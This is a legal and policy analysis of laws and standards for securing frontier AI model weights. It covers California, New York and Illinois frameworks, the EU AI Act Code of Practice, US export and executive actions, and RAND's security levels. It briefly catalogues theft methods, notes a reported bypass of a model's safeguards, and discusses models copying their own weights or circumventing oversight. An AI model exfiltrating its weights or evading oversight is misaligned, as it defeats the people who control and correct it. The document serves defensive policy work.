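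The ban on misleading statements is of limited help. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their framework. Alder would break this rule if it told customers that its weights were safe from organised crime, but it could comply by promising little and telling the truth. If Birch had believed its engineers were following the procedure, it could use the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so Birch would still be liable for breaking its framework.

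A regulator's best argument against Alder comes from the definitions. The law defines a frontier AI framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If theft of Alder's model could contribute to a catastrophe and its protocols would do almost nothing to prevent one, the Attorney General could argue that the document is not a framework. This argument would probably work against an empty document, but it would be much harder to use against a mediocre one, and Alder's encryption and access limits are real measures. SB 1047 went further here too, by requiring a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

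The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's law by requiring a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the framework language the same as California's, but the words quoted here differ. A statement such as "We protect our weights with industry-standard controls" may describe an approach, but it does not describe in detail how a company handles the security of its weights.

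New York's act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. The office could probably require every framework to name the attackers its defences are meant to stop, because the act expressly lets it consider additional publication requirements. A rule requiring every developer to be able to stop a particular attacker would be easier to challenge, because the act sets no such minimum.

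The description model has advantages. A regulator with few security experts can compare a developer's promise with a log of who copied what, and the developer knows in advance what the regulator will check. Developers can update their practices without waiting for the legislature. Other law may supply some of what the model lacks. The New York and Illinois acts leave duties under other laws intact, so someone harmed by a stolen AI model could still try to sue for negligence, where the test is reasonable care. A lawsuit would help only after the harm, and the plaintiff would have to prove that the theft led to it.

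### When the state duties begin

California's framework duty has applied since 1 January 2026, New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begins on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect a year before its framework duty, which Section 10(a) introduces with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both give the 2028 date.

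Summaries that give 2027 as the start date may be using the general effective date or an older draft. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, did not set a separate start date for the framework duty.

Illinois's ban on misleading statements applies during the year in between, because it has no delayed start and takes effect in January 2027. The act also penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and it defines such a framework by its content, whichever law required it. The Illinois Attorney General could therefore try to enforce a framework that a developer published for California. The developer would answer that Illinois's duty to comply starts only in 2028. That is the better reading, because otherwise the date in Section 10(a) would have little effect.

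### Whether "unreleased" covers a model on sale

All three state laws protect "unreleased" weights, but none defines the word. It clearly covers a model still in the laboratory and excludes one posted for download. Most leading models are in between, because the developer sells access through an app or interface but keeps the weights to itself.

One can argue from the text of the acts that offering a model through a paid interface releases its weights. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's "release date". The acts define "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for use, which covers a paid interface. On this reading, the model and its weights are both released from the release date, and the framework need not cover the weights' security after launch.

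The clause is better read as still covering weights that remain private after a model launches, because it refers to unreleased weights rather than the weights of unreleased models. The acts define a model weight as a numerical parameter, and a customer who pays for answers never receives the parameters. The narrow reading would also end the protection on launch day, just as the weights become more exposed, and it is hard to see why a legislature worried about theft would want that.

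A court should therefore treat weights as unreleased until the developer publishes them. The EU Code of Practice makes this explicit, since its security commitment lasts until the parameters are publicly available for download or the developer has securely deleted them. Still, a company facing a penalty could argue that "unreleased" is ambiguous and that the court should resolve the doubt in its favour. A developer can avoid the dispute by defining the term in its framework, and an auditor should look for that definition early.

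The same reading also covers some less common cases. A developer that places a copy with a cloud company under contract has not released the weights. If it publishes a basic model and sells an improved version, the improved version's weights remain unreleased because they are different numbers. If a thief posts the weights online, the developer still has not released them. It may be unable to prevent further copying by then, but it should continue to protect the copy it uses to serve customers from tampering.

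### What "unauthorized modification or transfer" reaches

"Modification" covers an intruder or employee who retrains the model without permission to weaken its refusals. "Transfer" covers copying the weights to a machine outside the company. It should also cover an accidental leak, such as an engineer putting a checkpoint in a publicly readable folder, because nobody authorised the transfer.

The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used the model without permission but did not alter or move its weights. SB 1047 would have covered "unauthorized access" and "misuse". SB 53 mentions unauthorised access to weights in its definition of a critical safety incident but not in its framework clause, which suggests that the clause does not cover access alone. The omission may make little practical difference, since a developer can hardly prevent copying without controlling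 access.

Distillation also falls outside the clause, because the distiller trains new weights on the model's answers. It is less clear whether the clause covers an attack that calculates some of the original weights from those answers. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this for under $20, recovering an entire layer of each of two small OpenAI models. No file left OpenAI's servers, but the attackers obtained some of the models' weights. A court would call this a transfer if it focused on the result, but might not if it read the word literally.

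The word "unauthorized" leaves a larger gap, because the developer decides what to authorise. If its chief executive approves sending a copy of the weights to a foreign subsidiary with weak security, the transfer is authorised and the clause doesn't prevent it. The clause would still cover a later theft from the subsidiary if the developer's framework extends to the weights held there.

The states' wording also may not cover a model that copies its own weights to an outside server, because the clause refers to "internal or external parties" and a party in law is normally a person or an organisation. However, the same list of framework subjects includes the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, so a developer that does not describe its precautions against self-copying under weight security should describe them there. The EU Code avoids this problem by treating exfiltration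 by a model as an insider threat.

### An adequate level of protection

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission would assess compliance by comparing the protection with the risk, so it can find a breach even if the provider has broken no promise.

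Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates what the comparison should include. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties. This one mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft, and extends protection across the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The Article does not distinguish between released and unreleased weights, so it avoids the problem that the word "unreleased" creates in the state laws.

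EU judges have yet to interpret "adequate" in this Article, but they have interpreted a similar requirement in EU data protection law, that security for personal data be "appropriate". In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inappropriate, and that the organisation, not the victim, has to prove that its measures were appropriate. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a theft would not automatically put a provider in breach, but the provider would need good records of what it had done and why.

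The AI Act may be stricter than the data protection rule, because Article 55(1)(d) leaves out the cost of security, which the data protection rule lists among the things to consider. EU law's general principle of proportionality still leaves some room to argue about cost, but a provider would have trouble arguing that protection was adequate merely because better protection was expensive.

This test reverses the results for Alder and Birch. Alder did what it had promised, but its security was probably too weak for a dangerous model. Birch's lapse might not matter if its remaining defences were adequate.

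### What the Code adds

The word "adequate" gives engineers little guidance, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code is voluntary, but under Article 55(2) providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate for this purpose.

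A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. Following the Code creates no such presumption, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that declines to sign can choose other measures, but it must show the Commission that they are an adequate means of compliance.

Measure 6.1 requires signatories to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers their protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It must also account for what the developer's models can do now and what they are likely to be able to do later.

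Alder could not satisfy this measure by planning only for careless employees and casual hackers. It must also plan for state spies if it expects them to target it. A small firm with an unremarkable model may honestly not expect that, but the maker of one of the world's strongest models would struggle to claim the same, particularly if it has publicly warned that foreign governments want its technology.

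Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet the goal, including those listed in an appendix to the Code. A signatory may replace some of the listed protections with others that achieve the same objectives. It may also introduce protections in stages as the model becomes more capable, so an early checkpoint with limited capabilities does not need the same protection as the finished model.

If a developer stages its protections, the stronger ones should be ready when the model reaches the relevant capability rather than months later, because the Security Goal has to reflect expected capabilities. But developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it, and by then the dangerous checkpoint already exists. A sensible plan therefore ties each stage to something measurable in advance, such as training compute, and leaves a margin in case the model gains capabilities earlier than expected.

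A signatory that misses its own Security Goal fails to follow the Code, so it can't simply point to the Code as evidence that it complies with the AI Act. Missing the goal does not by itself prove a breach of the Act, because the remaining protection could still be adequate.

### How the SL3 minimum disappeared

The Code's third draft, published in March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least SL3 "or equivalent", and higher levels in some circumstances. SL3 is the third of RAND's five security levels and is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The final text of July 2025 dropped the reference to SL3 and left developers to define the Security Goal themselves.

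The final Code does not explain this change, but its recitals offer a general rationale: methods for securing these models are still developing, measures should be proportionate to the risk, and providers should be free to find better ones. Other possible reasons are that RAND wrote its levels as a research benchmark, not a legal standard, and that SL3 would be expensive for a start-up whose model had only just passed 10^25 FLOP.

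These arguments are weaker than they look. The words "or equivalent" let a developer use other methods, and a minimum did not prevent the Code from requiring more for stronger models. A separate rule for weaker models could have addressed the start-up's case, and the final Code has such an exemption.

Removing SL3 lowered the minimum less than it might seem, at least on paper, because every Security Goal must still cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. But the Code no longer has a common measure of how capable those attackers might be. "Non-state external threats" could mean a lone amateur or a criminal organisation with a large budget. Two signatories with equally dangerous models may now prepare for different attackers. The AI Office would have to argue with each about what its model requires, whereas under the draft it could have started by asking whether the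 developer met SL3.

Companies reacted to the Code as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether the deletion affected any company's decision to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the Security Goal, and criticised other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation.

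A signatory that also has to comply with SB 53 should compare its Security Goal with its California framework. The Code requires it to report its safeguards to the AI Office, while California requires it to publish its framework, with any redactions needed for security. A company might promise the AI Office strong protection but publish a vaguer framework, which is harder to violate. California could still penalise the company if its public statements gave a materially misleading picture of how it manages the risk of theft.

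## Meeting US federal security conditions

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers in general to secure their model weights. Federal conditions apply in narrower situations, such as when a developer sells AI to the Pentagon or the Commerce Department restricts exports of a particular model. The two measures that dealt with weights most directly, a 2023 reporting order and a January 2025 export rule, no longer operate.

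| Federal measure | Status | Bearing on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Companies promised to protect unreleased weights |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations had to report their protections |
| AI diffusion export rule, January 2025 | Unenforced since May 2025 | Licences and secure storage for closed weights abroad |
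| Defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 | Binds the Pentagon, and contractors through their contracts | Physical and cyber protection against theft and tampering |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Early government access to models; no known storage rule |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Binding until lifted on 30 June | Licences for foreign access to two models |
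| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Weights absent from the listed commitments |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Proposed | An NSA guide to protecting weights |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | A framework covering nonpublic weights, with outside checks |
| American AI Security Act | Proposed | NSA review before release |
| Hazard-level framework, November 2026 | Policy paper | Safeguards that rise with the danger of the model |

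### The 2023 promises and the reporting order

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Whether a state law such as SB 53 counts as such regulation is debatable. The commitments are not a contract, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

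Three months later, Executive Order 14110 added compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or intended to, had to tell the government who owned and held the weights, what physical and cyber measures protected them, and how it protected the training run. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

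Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have reached only a quarter of that.

The order had no revenue test, so it covered well-funded start-ups that the state laws now exempt. But it only required companies to report information. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately, and the order did not require the company to maintain the security it described. The order's main advantage over a published framework was confidentiality, because companies could give the government details of their defences that would help attackers if published.

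In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The new administration said the order's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle private innovation.

### The export rule of January 2025

Five days before that revocation, the Commerce Department had published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mostly concerned AI chip exports, but it also controlled exports of closed weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and the weights of closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

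A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights abroad. Companies based in the United States or in one of eighteen allied countries could have used an exception if the site holding the weights met a list of security requirements. A US developer that wanted to serve customers from a foreign data centre would therefore have had to secure the site before copying the model to it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections mainly concerned the chip limits, but the announcement covered the weight controls too. The announcement did not formally repeal the rule, so a compliance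 officer should check whether the current regulations still contain the entry for weights, 4E091, before ignoring it.

General export law applies to model weights even without a special rule for them. For example, a developer needs a licence to send unpublished weights to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign parties.

Under the general export regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the sender encrypts it from end to end to a set standard, no third party has the keys, and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China and Russia. This would help a developer that keeps an encrypted backup in Ireland, for example. It probably would not help a developer that runs the model for customers on a server there, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

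### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. The 2025 rule had formally controlled weights, but the department abandoned it before most companies had to comply.

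The letter responded to a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards that could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. No one had stolen the weights, but the restriction still covered foreign nationals whom Anthropic employed in the United States. Export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if both parties are in the United States.

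Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. On 26 June the department allowed about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Mills, the department reversed its decision after negotiating safeguards with the company.

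The main lesson for a compliance team is that access to the weights inside the company can count as an export. During those eighteen days, a foreign engineer who opened a checkpoint could have caused an unlicensed export. Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A developer that may receive such a letter needs to know where every copy of its weights is, which accounts can read them and which of those accounts belong to foreign persons. It also needs a tested way to suspend those accounts without stopping essential work.

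Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons under these rules. Export controls also do not give employers general permission to hire only citizens. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the Justice Department's finding that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens. It is safer to restrict access to the controlled files and apply for a licence for anyone who needs one.

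A letter of this kind binds the company that receives it without a new public rule, so an auditor cannot find it in the published regulations and has to ask the developer. Because the letter named the models, it needed no compute threshold, and Commerce could restrict a leading model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in the same way. But it is hard to plan a security programme around such letters, because they can arrive at any time and their terms can change within days.

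### Early access for the government

Ten days before that letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to let the government test advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order suggests 30 days of access for the government and certain critical infrastructure operators, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring cyber abilities and deciding which models are "covered frontier models". The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

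The order does little directly for weight security. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from adversaries among the order's aims. But the security tasks described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concern the government's own computers, such as military and national security systems. Neither this aim nor these tasks oblige developers to protect their model weights.

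Early access could increase the exposure of weights, depending on how the government tests the model. Testers don't need a copy of the weights if they send requests through the developer's interface. But if they want to run the model on a classified network, the developer may have to hand over the weights, which a second organisation must then guard. The developer and the government should agree in writing where the copy will be stored, who can read it and when the government will delete it.

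The government may already have rules for storing a company's weights, but outsiders can't check. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration has not published its testing framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend, since publishing a cyber test may help attackers and lets developers train for it. The government has less reason to hide the general terms on which it stores weights.

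### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), they were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Later White House statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The Accord set no dates. In December the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reproduces:

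- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments mentions weights, theft or cybersecurity. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise summarises the Accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company would be sensible to include access limits and monitoring for its weights in its "technical safety controls", but it could leave them out and still meet every deadline. Stan adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

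The Accord is less specific about weight security than the 2023 commitments, which five of its six signatories had also made. Nvidia joined those commitments in September 2023, and xAI did not sign them. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the Accord's signatories. Their absence is significant because their data centres hold other developers' weights as well as their own.

A developer that wants the new auditor to help with weight security should include it in the auditor's instructions before signing the contract. The auditor could then compare the developer's actual controls with the frameworks that California and New York require.

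### Defence contracts

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework is meant for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such AI, and it covers model weights, source code and training data.

The framework must address risks including insiders, tampering, poisoned training data, supply chain weaknesses, and accidental exposure or theft. Protection should be strongest for the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. The section therefore lets the Pentagon require much more of a company that supplies a leading general-purpose model than of one that supplies a small program for sorting maintenance records.

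The act does not impose these protections on contractors by itself. The Pentagon first has to put the framework into its procurement rules or individual contracts. The act required a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the framework. A contractor should therefore check its own contract and the defence procurement rules for a clause requiring these protections.

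Older contract terms may apply in the meantime. Companies that handle certain sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 security requirements from the standards agency NIST and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The weights of an ordinary commercial model would not usually count as such information. They might if the developer had fine-tuned the model on controlled defence data, since models can sometimes reproduce their training data.

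To prevent theft, the procurement framework would have to cover every copy of the model, including those unrelated to the contract. If a developer sells the Pentagon the same model that it sells to everyone else, and secures only the servers that handle military requests, a thief can take an identical file from the commercial servers. Protecting only the military copy would still guard against tampering, because altering a commercial copy does not change the one the Pentagon uses.

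### Proposals in Congress

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act deals most directly with how to protect model weights. The bill would have the NSA write a security guide for the industry. PYMNTS reports that the guide would include procedures for protecting weights, controlling network access, reducing insider threats and countering espionage. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, Darin LaHood, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi backed the House version, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025). Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a Senate version.

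Developers would not have to follow the guide, but it could affect their legal position. An SB 53 framework has to address national standards and best practices, so a regulator could ask a developer why it ignored the NSA's advice. The guide would also let the NSA share some of what it knows about foreign attackers without disclosing secrets.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte, would turn the states' approach into federal law. Roll Call reports that the draft would require developers' frameworks to cover the cybersecurity of "nonpublic model weights". Keeping that wording in the final text would avoid the argument over "unreleased" in the state laws, because the weights of a model sold through an interface are plainly not public.

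A weak framework would also be less likely to satisfy the draft. Large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to check their compliance twice a year and judge whether the framework was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would audit the security measures that protect model weights.

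Obernolte and Trahan later introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

In June, Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that the president's AI executive order was purely voluntary and lacked "real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 18 September, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to one of the most powerful models before releasing it, so that the agency could test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

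Mills's account of the bill mentions no requirement for storing weights. If the NSA found a model dangerous, that would be a good reason to protect it better, but the review comes just before release, when the weights have already existed for weeks or months. "Full access" also leaves open, as the June order does, whether the NSA would receive a copy of the model or test it on the developer's premises.

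*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 policy paper with no named sponsor, proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, along with the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, to check whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

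The proposal has no compute threshold, so it could cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It would also stop developers with equally dangerous models from choosing very different levels of protection, which the state laws allow. However, the paper does not define "most advanced", so the agencies would need a test to decide which companies get examiners.

Its comparison with laboratories is only partly convincing. The US sorts work with pathogens into four biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling, but an AI developer often has to test a model to find out what it can do. A workable scheme would therefore need a provisional level before training starts, as with staged protections under the EU Code. Examiners with full access would also be insiders, so the government would have to vet and monitor them as carefully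 as developers should vet and monitor their own staff.

### The state duties still apply

None of these federal measures displaces the weight-security duties in California, New York or Illinois. The closest attempt was Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with rules the administration considers harmful. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so developers remain bound by SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

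Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, ArcaMax reports. That phrase would probably cover the state frameworks, at least as they apply during training, although the states could argue that securing the weights of a finished model is not development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and, in exchange, impose a federal duty of care. That duty may be closer to SB 1047's reasonableness test than to SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own published commitments.

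*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

A developer can usually comply with the federal and state requirements together. An export licence limits who may receive the weights, and a defence contract may require stronger security, but neither prevents the developer from following its state framework. Conflict is most likely over publication, if a contract or a classified programme forbids the developer to describe some of its defences. In that case, SB 53 allows redactions to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must explain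 in general terms what it has removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

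## Choosing a level of protection

"Adequate" and "reasonable" are too vague for an engineer to build to, so a developer first has to decide which attackers its protections should stop. It can describe that choice using a scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale has five classes of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. No state law or EU text requires a particular level, but a developer can use the levels to write its Security Goal under the EU Code or a specific promise in its state framework. An auditor can then compare the developer's protections with that goal or promise.

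### How RAND matched defences to attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. From the interviews and published cases it listed 38 methods of stealing weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a flaw that the company has not patched
- obtaining staff credentials by trickery or guesswork
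- breaking the access control system itself
- going round that system, for example by finding a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- difficult access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical entry, from planting a device to an armed break-in
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting people

RAND kept a method on the list if it found evidence of a successful attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them knew of attacks that never became public. Some of the methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

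The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic protections, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights. RAND placed the defence against each method in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Protection against eavesdropping on the weight storage, for instance, first appears in SL4. RAND then adjusted each level's list of measures with the experts, because some measures depend on others and any single one may fail.

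Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered these methods.

Each score describes a single operation, so it understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

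### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the most that an attacker can bring to one operation. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions.

| Class | People | Time and budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days, up to $1,000 | None |
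| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less money but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
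| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

An attacker's class depends on its resources, not on what type of group it is. A criminal gang with government backing may belong in OC4, and a poorly funded intelligence service in OC3. The same state can also fall into two classes, depending on how much it wants the model. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

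OC3 awkwardly combines outside gangs with insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher. The researcher needs little beyond the access they already have, which a gang lacks despite its money and tools. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap, so a developer that claims SL3 has to take both sets.

### What each level adds

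RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures that a system at that level would probably need. Each benchmark includes all the measures in the ones below it.

SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts". It consists of ordinary good practice at a company that uses modern cloud services: multifactor login, regular updates, access logs, and permissions limited to what each job requires.

SL2 can likely stop most professional opportunists, meaning capable hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. At this level, the developer keeps weights only on servers, tracks the copies, logs every sensitive interaction and pays outsiders to test its defences. RAND warns that SL2 does not address the threat from insiders, which is among the biggest remaining risks.

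SL3 can likely stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Under its benchmark, the developer assumes that some attackers are already inside or know of flaws nobody else has found. The developer therefore cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, limits them to a narrow interface, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and maintains two independent layers of security.

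SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. At this level the developer no longer trusts software alone at the critical points and enforces the most important limits in hardware. It needs four independent layers of protection and security staff with experience of intelligence agencies, and it also vets its investors.

A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest institutions. The benchmark requires a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and eight independent layers of security. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community.

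The higher levels are worded more weakly, with "likely" giving way to "could plausibly be claimed". The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also cover only "most" operations of the relevant kind, so a developer can meet SL4 and still have its weights stolen by a state.

### What a claimed level proves

Nobody issues certificates for these levels. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects security teams to adapt them. It does not specify which level a given model needs.

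The experts agreed much more on the lower levels than on the upper ones. They largely accepted the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

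Evidence about the strongest attackers is thin because successful spies stay hidden. RAND's interviewees said that most of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a scale built on known attacks probably underestimates those attackers. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that the attacking state is foreign. Weights are much harder to protect when the developer's own government is willing to raid it.

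These limits make a claim of "SL3" hard to enforce on its own. RAND also studied compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and concluded that a working regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, verification and enforcement. The security levels help only with the requirements.

A developer should therefore name the attackers and list the measures it relies on to stop them. The auditor can check each measure and then judge whether the attackers would still get past them. A list alone is not enough. RAND points out that extra work on one route does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer can do everything else well and still lose the weights through one forgotten copy.

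### Why general security standards are not enough

Many developers already hold general security certificates, and SB 53 requires them to describe how they use national and international standards. These standards help, but the common ones don't settle how well a developer must protect its weights.

Certification to ISO 27001, the best-known international standard, shows that a company has a system for managing information security. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and which controls suit its risks. A developer could hold a valid certificate that covers its customer service but not its training cluster, so an auditor should check the certificate's scope before relying on it.

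NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for US government systems, is more detailed but leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control requires two people to authorise certain actions, and the organisation decides which ones. A developer that lists payments over $1 million but not copying the weights has applied the control without protecting the model.

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems in general, from a small company's chatbot upwards, and do not specify how capable an attacker a frontier model should withstand.

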